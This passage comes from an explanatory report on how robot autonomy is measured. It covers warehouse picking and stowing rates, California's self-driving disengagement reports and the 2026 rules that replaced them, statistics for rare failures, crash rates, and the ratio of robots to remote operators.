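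The absolute rates are harder to interpret. The robots that averaged 224 in March ran the original program, which reached 308 in the trial. The trial cell may have had better conditions than the whole group, or the trial's average may have left out stoppages that the monthly average included. The 37% gap between these two rates for the same program is about six times the difference between the two programs. A press release could have compared 326 with the human rate of 243, both from the same paper, and reported that robots were a third faster than people.

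### Items per hour of human work

Robots can save labour even when they are slower than people. One person feeds three cells, which together stow 672 items an hour at the March rate. That is about 2.8 times the 243 items an hour a person stows by hand, not counting maintenance staff or any remote helpers.

The ratio falls once the rest of the floor is included. Suppose the robots reach their design target of 80% of items, and people stow the other 20% at their usual rate. For every 100 items, the person feeding the robots works 0.12 hours and the manual stowers work 0.08 hours, for a total of 0.20 hours, compared with 0.41 hours if people stowed everything. Output per worker-hour doubles instead of nearly tripling. The leftover items could well be slower to stow than average, which would reduce the gain further.

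If clearing up each dropped or damaged item also took somebody 30 seconds (a figure chosen for illustration), three cells would need another 16 minutes of work an hour. Combined with the 80% target, this would lower the ratio to about 1.8. People also drop and damage goods, so a proper comparison would count their mistakes too. Even the lowest of these ratios would mean a substantial saving in labour.

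### Fewer errors in suction picking

Another Amazon study, *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (Wang, van Baar and colleagues, 2025), focuses on errors. It used robots that lift items out of a pile with several suction cups. The researchers trained a model on 275,000 labelled picks to predict from camera images whether a proposed pick would work, then used it for about 17,000 attempts over one week.

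Wang and colleagues write that, compared with the existing method, the model can "potentially" reduce dropped items by 41%, failed picks by 38%, and cases of lifting two or more items at once by 2%. The word "potentially" makes this weaker evidence than the randomised trial of the stowing software. The reductions are also relative, so readers cannot tell from them how often the robots failed, and a 41% reduction matters far more if a robot drops 5% of its items than if it drops 0.1%. Multiple picks would barely fall, although Wang and colleagues count them among the costly errors because they cause further mistakes later in the process.

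The training data give a sense of how much picking success depends on the situation. In the main set, which mostly covers items with nothing on top of them, successes outnumber failures by 11 to 1, or about 92% success. In a set where the robots tried randomly chosen pick points, including on partly covered items, the ratio is 4.4 to 1, or 81%. In a set of boxes, bags and envelopes from a different job, it is 2 to 1, or 67%. These examples were collected for training, so the ratios may not match the robots' everyday success rates. But the range from 67% to 92% is wider than most differences between grasping programs.

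### Who does the picking

Some published totals count work that robots did not do alone. Locus Robotics, for example, makes mobile robots that travel to a shelf, where a worker takes down the item and puts it on the robot. The company includes these items in its pick totals. The totals are a fair measure of how much customers use the robots, which save workers a lot of walking, but they don't show how well robots can grasp items.

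Amazon's stowing robot divides the work the other way, with a person separating items from the pile before the robot puts them away. In the 2016 challenge, the robots had to separate the items themselves. Hudson and colleagues chose to keep a person at this step because people are good at spotting damaged goods and solving problems, so the person's presence does not necessarily mean that a robot could not do it. Still, an hourly rate for a station where a person feeds the robot covers less of the job than a rate for a robot that works from the box.

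The station can also make the task easier. Cartman's team replaced the shelf with two open-topped boxes, so the robot could reach everything from above. Several teams in 2016 placed a board under the shelf to guide dropped items into the box, which improved their scores without improving their grasping. Warehouse operators make similar changes for good commercial reasons. They may also put two arms at one station and publish the combined rate. A reader who mistook that for one robot's rate would think the robot was twice as fast as it is.

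### Comparisons that hold

Put in order of date, the measured rates do not form a trend:

| Year | Robot and job | Items per hour | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Challenge winner, picking | 30 | 25 known products, loosely packed |
| 2016 | Challenge winner, picking | 37 | Fuller bins, less time |
| 2016 | The same robot, stowing | 92 | Free to take the top item first |
| 2017 | Cartman, stowing and picking | 51 | Half the items new, storage built by the team |
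| 2020 | Dex-Net 4.0, emptying a bin | Over 300 | Any item counts |
| 2021 | Moving cubes between bins | 384 to 702 | Identical cubes, several at once in the higher rates |
| 2023 | Part of Dex-Net 4.0 in another laboratory | 144 | Slower equipment, no suction cup |
| 2025 | Amazon's stowing robot | 224 | Working warehouse, a person feeds the items |
| 2026 | *Pickalo*, factory bins | 578 to 616 | Three types of part |

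The jobs in the table vary in difficulty from row to row, and those differences outweigh any change in the robots. Read as a time series, the table would show robots slowing down after 2021 and then more than doubling their speed in a year. Adding the rates that executives claimed in 2020 would make Amazon's 2025 robot look slower by a factor of four or five.

The two most comparable results across the decade are for stowing, at 92 items an hour in 2016 and 224 in 2025. The 2016 robot handled 12 items from a set of 39. Amazon's robot has stowed hundreds of thousands of items in a warehouse with more than a million different products, placing them behind elastic bands in bins that were often crowded. This is good evidence that robots have become more reliable over long periods and can handle a wider range of objects. It is much weaker evidence of progress in grasping from a pile, which only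 the 2016 robot did itself.

Dividing robot rates by human rates makes them easier to compare, but only if the people did the same job. The best robot of 2015 worked at about 7% of the human rate that Correll and colleagues give, and Amazon's stowing robot worked at 92% of the rate of people stowing at Amazon. The first human rate, 400 items an hour, is for picking and the second, 243, is for stowing, so part of the rise comes from the change of job. Using 243 for both years would put the 2015 robot at 12%, which still leaves a large gain of uncertain size.

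The valid comparisons are narrower. Robots and people working on one floor in March 2025 handled similar goods and similarly full cabinets. The stowing software trial compared two programs in one cell, with cabinets assigned at random, and the 2023 laboratory test compared six grasping programs on one robot. Each comparison shows how methods differed at one time and place, but none gives a rate of progress from year to year. Measuring that rate would require a warehouse operator to publish the same comparison every year, along with the share of items the robots accept and the hours people spend feeding them and cleaning up.

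The share of items a robot handles matters because a small change in it can look like a technical advance. Suppose a robot needs 8 seconds for an easy item and 20 seconds for an awkward one. If 20% of its items are awkward, it handles 346 an hour. If the warehouse sends half of the awkward items to human workers, only about 11% of the robot's items are awkward, and it handles about 386 an hour, an 11% gain with no change to the machine. The human workers would slow down as they took on the awkward items, so the robot would also appear to gain on them.

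## What did miles per disengagement measure, and why did California drop it?

California came closer than any warehouse operator to publishing the same figure every year. From 2014 its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report their test miles and disengagements (switches to manual driving). Dividing the miles by the disengagements gives miles per disengagement, the road counterpart of a warehouse robot's mean time between interventions. Claims Journal (2020) described the reports as the only standardised public measure of self-driving technology in the United States. The last reports cover December 2024 to November 2025, when test cars drove more than 9 million miles (California DMV, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test*, 2026). The DMV abolished the requirement two months after publishing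 them.

### Waymo's record and its rivals'

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, has one of the longest records. Each reporting year runs from December to November, but the 2015 figures cover two extra months.

| Reporting year | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 424,331 | 341 | 1,244 |
| 2016 | 635,868 | 124 | 5,128 |
| 2017 | about 353,000 | 63 | 5,596 |
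| 2018 | about 1.26 million | 114 | 11,017 |
| 2019 | about 1.45 million | 110 | 13,219 |
| 2020 | 628,839 | 21 | 29,945 |
| 2021 | about 2.3 million | 292 | about 7,900 |
| 2025 | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |

The first two rows come from the company's filing, Waymo (2016). The trade publication The Robot Report lists the causes of the 63 disengagements in 2017, and Waymo (2019) gives the rate for 2018. The rates for 2019 and 2020 are from Crowe (2021), *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*. The counts for 2018 and 2019 are derived from a two-year total of 224 disengagements in 2.71 million miles, reported by Hong, Min and colleagues (2021) in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*. That total fits the yearly rates only if there were 114 disengagements in 2018 and 110 in 2019. The 2021 figures are from techyes, and the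 2025 figures are from the campaign group Consumer Watchdog's tally in *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*.

Waymo's miles per disengagement grew 24-fold between 2015 and 2020, then fell by almost three-quarters in a single year. Cruise, owned by General Motors, rose from 1,254 miles in 2017 to 5,205 in 2018, 12,221 in 2019 and 28,520 in 2020, according to The Robot Report and Crowe. Zoox, which Amazon bought in 2020, rose from 283 miles in 2017 to 1,923 in 2018, then stayed near 1,600 for two years. By 2025 it had reached 60,682, three times Waymo's figure.

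These figures may not show steady progress or that Zoox is now ahead. The California DMV says the reports were not designed for comparing companies. In a guide to arguing that autonomous systems are safe, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) found that the lowest rate any company achieved fell from 195 disengagements per million miles in 2016 to 76 in 2019. They considered the trend promising on its face but listed reasons to distrust it.

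Even within one company, the overall rate can hide what improved. Waymo's filing shows that its disengagement rate fell by 75% between 2015 and 2016. Disengagements in which the car detected a fault in its own equipment, such as a broken wire or an odd sensor reading, fell by 89%, while those in which a test driver took over for safety fell by only 19%, from 0.16 to 0.13 per thousand miles. Most of the improvement therefore came from the car detecting fewer equipment faults, using thresholds that Waymo set, and there was much weaker evidence that it drove better.

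### What counted as a disengagement

As Waymo quotes it, the DMV's rule covered disengagements when the system detected a failure of the technology or when safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately. The DMV said at the time that this definition would spare companies from reporting "each common or routine disengagement". Waymo's cars switched in and out of automated mode many thousands of times a year, and the company told its drivers to take over whenever they had any doubt. It then replayed the takeovers in a simulator to predict what the car would have done without them, which helped it judge which ones mattered for safety. Waymo reported 124 disengagements in 2016.

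*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020), a paper by Waymo staff, gives an idea of how many events this process leaves out. It covers 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, Arizona, mostly in 2019, and counts any switch out of automated mode as a disengagement, which it notes is broader than California's definition. In the paper's simulations, 29 disengagements would have led to contact with something, and more than 99.9% would not have. That implies more than 29,000 disengagements, or at least one every 210 miles on average. In California in 2019, Waymo reported one every 13,219 miles. The roads differed, but a gap of more than 60-fold must come mainly from the definition.

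Bloomfield and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that about one in five of the driver takeovers Waymo reported prevented a collision. The reported takeovers were evidently a small share of the total, and more serious than most.

Other companies were probably less selective. In Crowe's table for 2020, Toyota reported 1,215 disengagements in 2,875 miles, or one every 2.4 miles, and Mercedes reported 1,167 in 29,984 miles. Taken literally, the figures mean that Toyota's cars needed help over 12,000 times as often as Waymo's. Claims Journal reported that Apple went from about one mile per disengagement to 118 in a year while greatly reducing its test miles. A change in counting or routes is a more likely cause than a hundredfold improvement in the car. According to The Robot Report's account of the 2023 reports, each company decided for itself what counted as a disengagement.

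The difference between the broad and narrow meanings may also explain a discrepancy in Waymo's numbers. A letter from Senator Markey's office (2026) repeats a 2021 Reuters story in which an anonymous former remote operator said he had to disengage the system and intervene about 30 times a day. Waymo reported 21 disengagements in California for all of 2020. The letter says the reason for the discrepancy is unclear. The operator's claim is second-hand, and nobody has published the logs behind it. But help from remote staff is different from a test driver taking the wheel, so the numbers could both be true if the operator counted every request for help and Waymo counted only those that met the state's definition.

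In its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 regulations, the DMV now describes its old rule more broadly, as requiring companies to report any deactivation of automated mode, including precautionary and routine ones. The narrower reading has better support. It matches the wording that Waymo quoted, the DMV's explanation at the time, and the definition in the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). But the DMV's later account may well describe what some companies did in practice. A company that followed the broad reading would look far worse in the series than an equally good one that followed the narrow reading.

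### Roads, vehicles and test drivers

On the California DMV's standard form, the *Annual Report of Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement* (2020), companies entered the type of road for each disengagement but only a monthly total of miles for each car, so nobody could calculate separate rates for freeways and city streets. Bloomfield and colleagues expected fewer disengagements on freeways because crowded streets are harder to drive on. But a study of the reports up to 2018, summarised by Ward (2024) in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, found that systems were less likely to disengage on streets than on freeways. Without separate mileage for each type of road, the reports cannot show which is correct.

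Companies also tested in different places. Hong and colleagues describe Cruise as testing in urban San Francisco and Zoox in the city's downtown, while most of Waymo's miles in 2016 were on suburban streets around Mountain View. In 2019 Cruise's distance per disengagement was only 8% shorter than Waymo's. Cruise's software may have been better than Waymo's if its streets were still much harder to drive, but the reports contain no adjustment for difficulty.

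A lower figure need not mean a worse vehicle, because the surroundings can also affect it. *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics* (Paz, Lai and colleagues, 2020) reports a small experiment with one self-driving mail cart on two routes across a university campus in San Diego. The same safety driver made every intervention. The cart averaged 414 metres between interventions in the summer of 2019 and 283 metres in the autumn, a fall of 32%. The researchers attributed the fall to students returning and filling the paths. The evidence is limited, though, because the cart drove only 90 kilometres under its own control and its software may have changed.

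The same caution applies to Waymo's poor result in 2021. The company attributed its 292 disengagements that year to the introduction of a new vehicle. New hardware is a normal part of development, and a company that never tried anything new would have had fewer disengagements. Waymo had told the DMV as early as 2016 that it was testing to gather data safely and was not trying to minimise disengagements.

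Nuro, which is preparing a robotaxi with Uber, had a similar fall. Its miles per disengagement dropped from 2,044 in 2024 to 646 in 2025, and its test miles dropped by a quarter. Consumer Watchdog, which was campaigning against an Uber-backed ballot measure on legal liability, presented the fall as proof that the technology was unready. That may be right, but the totals would look the same if Nuro had moved its testing to harder routes or newer equipment.

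The disengagement rate also depends on the test drivers. Ward cites a study of the reports up to 2020, which found that drivers initiated 80% of disengagements because a manoeuvre made them uncomfortable or they did not trust the car enough. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that the rate may fall as drivers come to trust a car, even if its software stays the same.

The written explanations might have helped readers sort out these causes, but companies filled them in from templates. Ward collected all 6,584 disengagements that 21 companies reported for 2023 and found only 312 distinct descriptions. He notes that researchers who tried to turn earlier reports into simulated test scenes often could not reconstruct what had happened.

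### Miles outside the reports

Companies had to report disengagements only for miles driven under a testing permit. Once a company earned a deployment permit, which allows it to charge passengers, it did not have to report disengagements on miles driven under that permit. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between the start of 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the Assembly committee, or about 22 million a year. Its disengagement report for 2025 covers 3.3 million. The state's main measure of progress therefore mostly left out the cars that had progressed furthest, and Waymo's figure covered only the driving it was still testing.

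This also distorted the statewide total. The California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) reports 4.5 million test miles for 2024, half the previous year's total. The fall was probably due in part to Waymo's move into commercial service and in part to the collapse of Cruise, which lost its driverless permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian 20 feet in October 2023. Test miles could therefore fall because a company had succeeded or because it had failed.

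The reports also left out driver-assistance systems. The engineering society SAE grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2 a person must supervise constantly, and from Level 3 the system does the driving under set conditions. California required reports only from Level 3 upwards. Crowe explains that Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" counted as Level 2, so Tesla reported no test miles for 2020 even though it had a testing permit.

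### The rules of April 2026

The DMV adopted new regulations on 28 April 2026, following a first draft in August 2024. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* says that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It also says that unnamed "stakeholders" had asked for a replacement because they found it burdensome to report routine deactivations. The companies that had to file the reports had the clearest reason to ask. Cruise and Waymo had both criticised the measure for years, and Waymo did so even in the year it ranked first.

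Companies must now report:

- **System failures**, when a test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation stops the automated system from reliably doing its share of the driving.
- **Immobilisations**, when a driverless car stops in a live traffic lane and cannot continue until somebody retrieves it or drives it, on the spot or remotely.
- **Hard braking**, when a car on a road with a limit of at least 35 miles per hour slows by 3 metres per second or more, with deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second.
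- **Miles travelled**, in testing and in commercial service.

They must also report crashes in the federal format, and police can now issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

A crash in October 2021 supports the DMV's complaint about the old measure. A Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a sign within 2.5 seconds of its automated system shutting down. Investigators found that the system shut down because its software mistook tiny rounding errors for a wrong location. Pony.ai had reported one disengagement every 10,738 miles for 2020, the fourth-best figure in the state. The old measure counted a shutdown that led to a crash the same as a driver touching the brake as a precaution.

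The new measures close the largest gap, because all of them except hard braking also apply to cars in commercial service. Before the change, the DMV learned of stranded driverless cars only from social media and news reports, according to the Assembly committee. Reports of immobilisations must now include how many minutes the car was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on a railway line.

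The definition of immobilisation still has gaps. The committee cites the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, when traffic lights failed and Waymo cars stopped in the road, as an example, but adds that the cars eventually completed their trips. If they did so without anyone driving them, those stops would seem to fall outside the definition, however long they lasted. A car that waits for advice from a remote assistant and then carries on would also not count.

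System failures are a narrower category than the old disengagements, and some of the events they may exclude are relevant to capability. Of the 124 disengagements Waymo reported in 2016, the company attributed 51 to software discrepancies, which would probably still count. It attributed another 30 to an "unwanted maneuver", in which the car did something the driver did not like, though nothing had necessarily broken. Companies could now reasonably leave such events out, even though anyone tracking adaptive autonomy would want a record of when a working system showed poor judgement.

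Reports of hard braking may capture some of it. The Assembly committee cites a study in which 58% of the crashes that self-driving companies reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions, and federal investigators opened a case on Cruise after complaints that its cars braked too hard. But companies don't have to report hard braking on streets with lower speed limits or in commercial service. None of the new measures can be converted into miles per disengagement, so the old series ends, and the new ones will take several years to show a trend.

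### How much a run without failures proves

Both the old series and the new one count rare events, whose rates are hard to measure precisely. If a car fails at a constant rate of λ per mile and its failures are independent, the chance that it drives n miles without one is e^(−λn). A clean run is good evidence against any rate that would make such a run less than 5% likely. Solving e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λ ≈ 3.0 / n. So after n miles with no failures, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 / n, a result known as the rule of three.

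Cruise's 2020 results illustrate the rule. The company said it had gone the last three months of the year without a reportable disengagement and called this a tenfold improvement on the year before. If it drove a quarter of its annual miles in that time, about 193,000 (an assumption, since miles varied from month to month), those months would show only that the true rate was below one per 64,000 miles. Cruise also claimed more than 60,000 miles per disengagement for the second half of the year, so the final three months did not show that its cars were still improving.

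Small nonzero counts cause the same problem. AutoX ranked third in California in 2020 with 20,367 miles per disengagement, based on two disengagements in 40,734 miles. The 95% confidence interval for its true figure is about 5,600 to 168,000 miles. The interval is roughly 19,600 to 48,400 for Waymo, which had 21 disengagements, and 19,600 to 43,300 for Cruise, which had 27. The data don't show which of these two leaders had the higher true figure, and AutoX could have been far better or far worse than either.

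Deaths are much rarer than disengagements. Americans suffer about 1.1 road deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that they are no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock of the research institute RAND made this calculation well known in 2016. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take almost 9 billion miles at the human rate, because the relative uncertainty in a count shrinks with the square root of the count, and reaching 20% requires about 96 deaths.

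California's new rules set thresholds far below this. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must complete 50,000 test miles in a light vehicle with a safety driver, and then another 50,000 without one, before they can apply for commercial deployment. For heavy trucks, each stage is 500,000 miles. Bloomfield and colleagues cite an estimate of 4.7 crashes per million miles for American cars in 2018. At that rate, an ordinary driver would have a 79% chance of covering 50,000 miles without a crash, so a clean record over that distance is weak evidence that the robot drives as well. The threshold is better understood as a minimum amount of experience. The DMV also asks for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe.

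Evidence from outside the road test can reduce the mileage required. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a method that starts with engineers' existing confidence from component tests and simulation, and calculates how many failure-free miles would raise it to 95%. If they are already 90% sure that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 miles, the distance can fall to a feasible level. But the result depends on how sound that starting confidence is. The miles must also come from a single version of the software, and companies may update theirs often.

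### Crashes per mile

Crashes are closer than disengagements to what the public cares about, and companies have less freedom in deciding what counts as a crash, though they still have some. For example, Schwall and colleagues counted every contact that Waymo's cars had in their 6.1 million Phoenix miles, even a pedestrian walking into a stationary car, and added the contacts that simulation predicted would have happened if test drivers had not taken over.

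| What is counted | Events | Per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| All contacts, real and simulated | 47 | 7.7 |
| Real contacts only | 18 | 3.0 |
| Airbag deployed or expected to deploy, real and simulated | 8 | 1.3 |
| Airbag deployed or expected to deploy, real only | 3 | 0.5 |

Compared with the estimated 4.7 crashes per million miles for American cars, Waymo looks about 60% worse than people in the first row and almost ten times better in the last. Neither comparison is fair, because people rarely report contacts as slight as some of Waymo's, and the human figure includes many crashes too mild to set off an airbag. Leaving out the simulated events credits the car with the skill of the person supervising it.

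In 14 of the 18 real contacts, another vehicle rear-ended the Waymo car. Schwall and colleagues attribute nearly all the events to mistakes by other road users. But a car that brakes unexpectedly can make rear-end collisions more likely, which is one reason California now wants hard braking reported.

In 2020, Waymo's driverless mileage was too small to judge safety. Its cars had one collision in 65,000 driverless miles around Phoenix, or 15 per million miles, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 86. Waymo has since driven far enough for some comparisons. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about 290 crashes over the 61.5 million Californian miles, enough to measure a crash rate to within roughly 12%, but only 0.7 deaths. Even if nobody had died in a crash with a Waymo car on those miles, human drivers would have had about an even chance of the same result.

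Waymo compares its crashes with human benchmarks on its public Safety Impact Data Hub. The September 2025 release notes (Waymo, 2025) list a download for a "dynamic" benchmark, which adjusts the human crash rate to match where the company's cars drive. This adjustment can change whether the cars appear safer than human drivers. Suppose people have 2 injury crashes per million miles on city streets and 0.5 on freeways, and drive equally far on each, for an average of 1.25. A robotaxi that drives only on city streets and has 1.5 injury crashes per million miles would have a rate 20% higher than the average driver's but 25% lower than that of people on the same streets. The second comparison is the right one for judging the robotaxi's skill, but it depends on a good estimate of the human rate on those streets.

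Waymo has an interest in the outcome, but outsiders can check its crash counts against the reports it must file with the federal road-safety agency, NHTSA. Those reports alone do not give a crash rate. The Assembly committee counted 927 crashes reported by self-driving companies in the 12 months before June 2026, and 218 crashes with injuries and two deaths since 2021, but it did not include the miles that all the companies drove. NHTSA also changed its reporting requirements in June 2025, and Waymo had to adapt its data, so a rise or fall in the number of crashes around that date may partly reflect the new rules.

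### Tesla owners' own counts

Because Tesla's supervised system was never included in California's disengagement reports, the most widely quoted figures for it come from owners who log their drives and disengagements on public trackers. These logs cover far more places than one company's test fleet, and they are often the only independent evidence about a new software version. They have every weakness of the DMV series and some of their own. Each owner decides which takeovers were "critical", nobody audits the entries, and people who keep a log may not drive like other owners.

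Owners also choose when to switch the system on. An owner who takes over before a junction that the car handles badly keeps a likely failure out of the record, so the figure improves because the owner has learned the car's limits. The counts for each software version are often small too. If a version had 30 critical disengagements in 10,000 logged miles, for example, the average would be 333 miles, but the true value could be anywhere from about 230 to 490, so the next version could score 450 without being any better.

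Comparing versions is still the best use of these logs, provided the same owners drive the same routes with both. Comparing them with Waymo's 19,234 miles per disengagement is much less defensible, because Waymo's figure comes from trained test drivers and leaves out takeovers the company judged routine, while a tracker reflects whatever its volunteers found alarming.

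## What does the number of robots per remote operator say about autonomy?

A driverless car has no safety driver to take over, so its nearest equivalent to a disengagement is a call to a remote operator. Companies seldom publish how often their robots make these calls, but some disclose their operator ratio, the number of robots in service per remote operator on duty. Readers take a high ratio as a sign that the robots rarely need help. For example, Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi* put Waymo's ratio at about 41 cars per operator and treated it as support for the company's claim that software controls its cars the vast majority of the time. Whether the ratio supports that claim depends on how long each call lasts and how busy the operators are.

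### Advising a robot and driving it

In remote assistance, a distant person advises a robot that keeps control of its own motion. The assistant might confirm that a road is closed or suggest a path around an obstacle, and the car decides whether to follow the suggestion. In remote driving, also called teleoperation, the person controls the robot's motion directly. A remote driver can handle only one robot at a time, whereas an assistant can switch to another car within seconds.

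Both kinds of work usually happen in a control centre with several roles. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) distinguishes a fleet manager, who watches many vehicles for trouble, from a remote operator, who deals with one vehicle at a time. A company that counts only remote operators will report more vehicles per operator than one that also counts fleet managers.

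The best account of current practice in the United States comes from an inquiry by Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts, who wrote to seven self-driving companies on 3 February 2026. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) explains that the trucking company's specialists can only give information or advice. May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Zoox described similar limits. Waymo described a tool with which an agent could prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, but the company had never used it outside training. Only Tesla allows remote driving, which it describes as a last resort for moving a stranded car, starting from a standstill and never exceeding 10 mph.

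### Fan-out

Researchers on human-robot interaction worked out how many robots one person can serve well before robotaxis existed. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call this number fan-out. They start from neglect time, which is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to set it right. So:

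fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

If a car runs alone for 59 minutes and then needs one minute of help, one operator can in principle handle 60 such cars, a fan-out of 60. Fan-out equals 1 divided by the share of time a robot needs a person, so a large improvement in a robot that needs a lot of help barely raises it, while a small improvement in one that needs little help can double it. Cutting the share from 100% to 50% raises fan-out from 1 to 2, but cutting it from 2% to 1% raises fan-out from 50 to 100.

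Neglect time and interaction time can also change without any improvement in the robot. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a slower robot takes longer to reach its next obstacle, which lengthens neglect time, and that an operator who distrusts a robot steps in sooner, which shortens it. Interaction time depends on the screen and controls as well as the problem. If a better interface cut interaction time from 60 seconds to 30 in the example above, fan-out would rise from 60 to 119 with the same car.

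The formula also applies to the picking arms in the earlier example. Robot A ran for 450 seconds between hard failures. If a remote operator clears each failure in 10 seconds, one person can serve 46 such arms. If somebody has to walk over and spend 90 seconds on each failure, one person can serve 6.

These numbers are ceilings, because they assume that somebody attends to every robot the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time a robot spends waiting:

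fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With one minute of waiting per request, the car's fan-out falls from 60 to about 30. Cummings and Mitchell used data from people supervising four simulated drones on a military mission and found that including waits cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%. The largest cause was operators failing to notice a drone in trouble. Even with a highly automated system that brought only exceptions to the operator, capacity fell by 36%. They also cite studies in which performance suffered badly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time.

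A person can supervise far fewer robots by watching them than by answering their calls. In the 2026 study *FleetScape*, expert pilots supervised drones on a three-dimensional mixed-reality map, and the practical limit was around ten. Waymo's agents don't watch particular cars. A car requests advice, and the agent who answers returns to a pool afterwards. This largely removes the need for agents to notice problems themselves, but cars may still have to wait for a free agent.

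### Requests that arrive together

Call centres face the same problem and staff for it with a formula called Erlang C, which Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, applies to remote operators. Let A be the workload, meaning the average number of agents who would be busy if no caller ever waited, and N the number of agents on duty. The chance that a request has to wait is:

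P = X / (S + X)

where X = (A^N / N!) × N / (N − A), and S is the sum of A^i / i! for i from 0 to N − 1.

Suppose again that each car needs one minute of help an hour, and that the company wants no more than one request in ten to wait. The formula then gives:

| Cars on the road | Agents needed | Cars per agent | Share of time agents are busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3 | 20 | 33% |
| 600 | 16 | 38 | 63% |
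| 6,000 | 115 | 52 | 87% |

The cars are identical in every row. The ratio rises because a larger pool of agents evens out random bunching in requests, so each agent spends less time waiting for them. Agents who are busy 87% of the time would exceed the 70% that Cummings and Mitchell's sources regard as sustainable, so a careful company would hire more. Growth alone can therefore raise the ratio, which can look like progress in autonomy.

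Goodall also reports an estimate that 19,072 remote operators, working in shifts, could support all driving in the United States. The estimate assumes one five-minute call every 397 hours of driving, the rate implied by Waymo's reported disengagements in California in 2018. Each operator would spend about 1,100 hours a year on calls, a little over half of a normal working year. But companies reported only a small, selected share of takeovers as disengagements, so the assumed call rate is probably far too low.

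Erlang C assumes that requests arrive independently. Goodall considers cases where they would not, such as a government shutting the roads or jammming the cars' signals. About 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston at any moment, and if they all needed a remote driver at once, the operators for the whole country could serve only about one in eight of them.

Requests can also bunch for less dramatic reasons. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2020) analyses a system in which a car that expects difficulty sends out several simulations of what may happen next, and different people advise on each, so one car creates a batch of tasks. Larger batches make the advice safer but require more staff, so a company could lower its number of cars per operator by being more careful. Even so, the paper concludes that remote support already needs substantially fewer people than putting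 a safety driver in every car.

### Waymo's 70 agents

Waymo disclosed in *Advice, not control* (17 February 2026) that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time. Its 3,000 vehicles drove over four million miles a week. Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology* described the number of agents as an important clue to how often the cars need help.

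The ratio is about 43 vehicles per agent. A week contains 168 hours, so 70 agents work 11,760 agent-hours, and the fleet covers about 340 miles for each of them. To get from there to the distance between calls, one needs the average length of a session, s, in seconds, and the share of time that agents are busy, u:

miles per session = 340 × s / (3,600 × u)

Waymo has published neither value. It told Markey that an interaction "typically lasts only seconds". The table gives the result for a range of assumptions:

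| Average session | Agents busy 25% of the time | Busy 50% | Busy 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 6 miles | 3 miles | 2 miles |
| 1 minute | 23 miles | 11 miles | 8 miles |
| 5 minutes | 113 miles | 57 miles | 40 miles |

The figure of 70 agents is consistent with a session every 2 miles or every 113 miles. In the laboratory work for *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood measured fan-out and the time a robot stays active, then used the equation to calculate interaction time. Waymo has published only one of these three quantities, so outsiders cannot calculate the other two.

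The cars also send more requests than agents answer, because the car resolves "a vast majority" of them itself before an agent responds, according to the company's letter. If that meant 80%, cars with an answered session every 11 miles would be sending a request about every two miles. Some requests have little to do with driving, such as checking whether a car is empty or clean. The 70 also include the Event Response Team, which handles collisions, police and towing, jobs that presumably take much longer than a few seconds.

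The figures limit how much time people can spend helping the cars. At 340 miles per agent-hour, agents can spend an average of at most 10.6 seconds on each mile, even if they work without pause. If the cars average 15 mph (an assumption), a mile takes 240 seconds, so a person could be attending to a moving car for no more than about 4% of its driving time. Remote staff therefore can't be secretly driving the whole fleet. But this doesn't show that the cars could manage without them, because a car stuck on a blocked street may need a few seconds of advice to get moving again.

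In November 2023, weeks after losing its driverless permits, Cruise said its cars started a remote session about every four to five miles and received help 2% to 4% of the time. It had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. Needing help 2% to 4% of the time implies that one assistant could support at most 25 to 50 cars, so Cruise ran below that limit, with its assistants busy between 30% and 80% of the time.

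Waymo's ratio in 2026 is more than twice Cruise's in 2023, but that alone does not show that its cars ask for help less often. If they started a session every 4.5 miles, each agent would handle about 76 sessions an hour, and at 24 seconds each, those would keep the agent busy only half the time. Waymo's cars probably do need less help than Cruise's did, given how much further they drive without a safety driver.

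### Seven companies and one missing number

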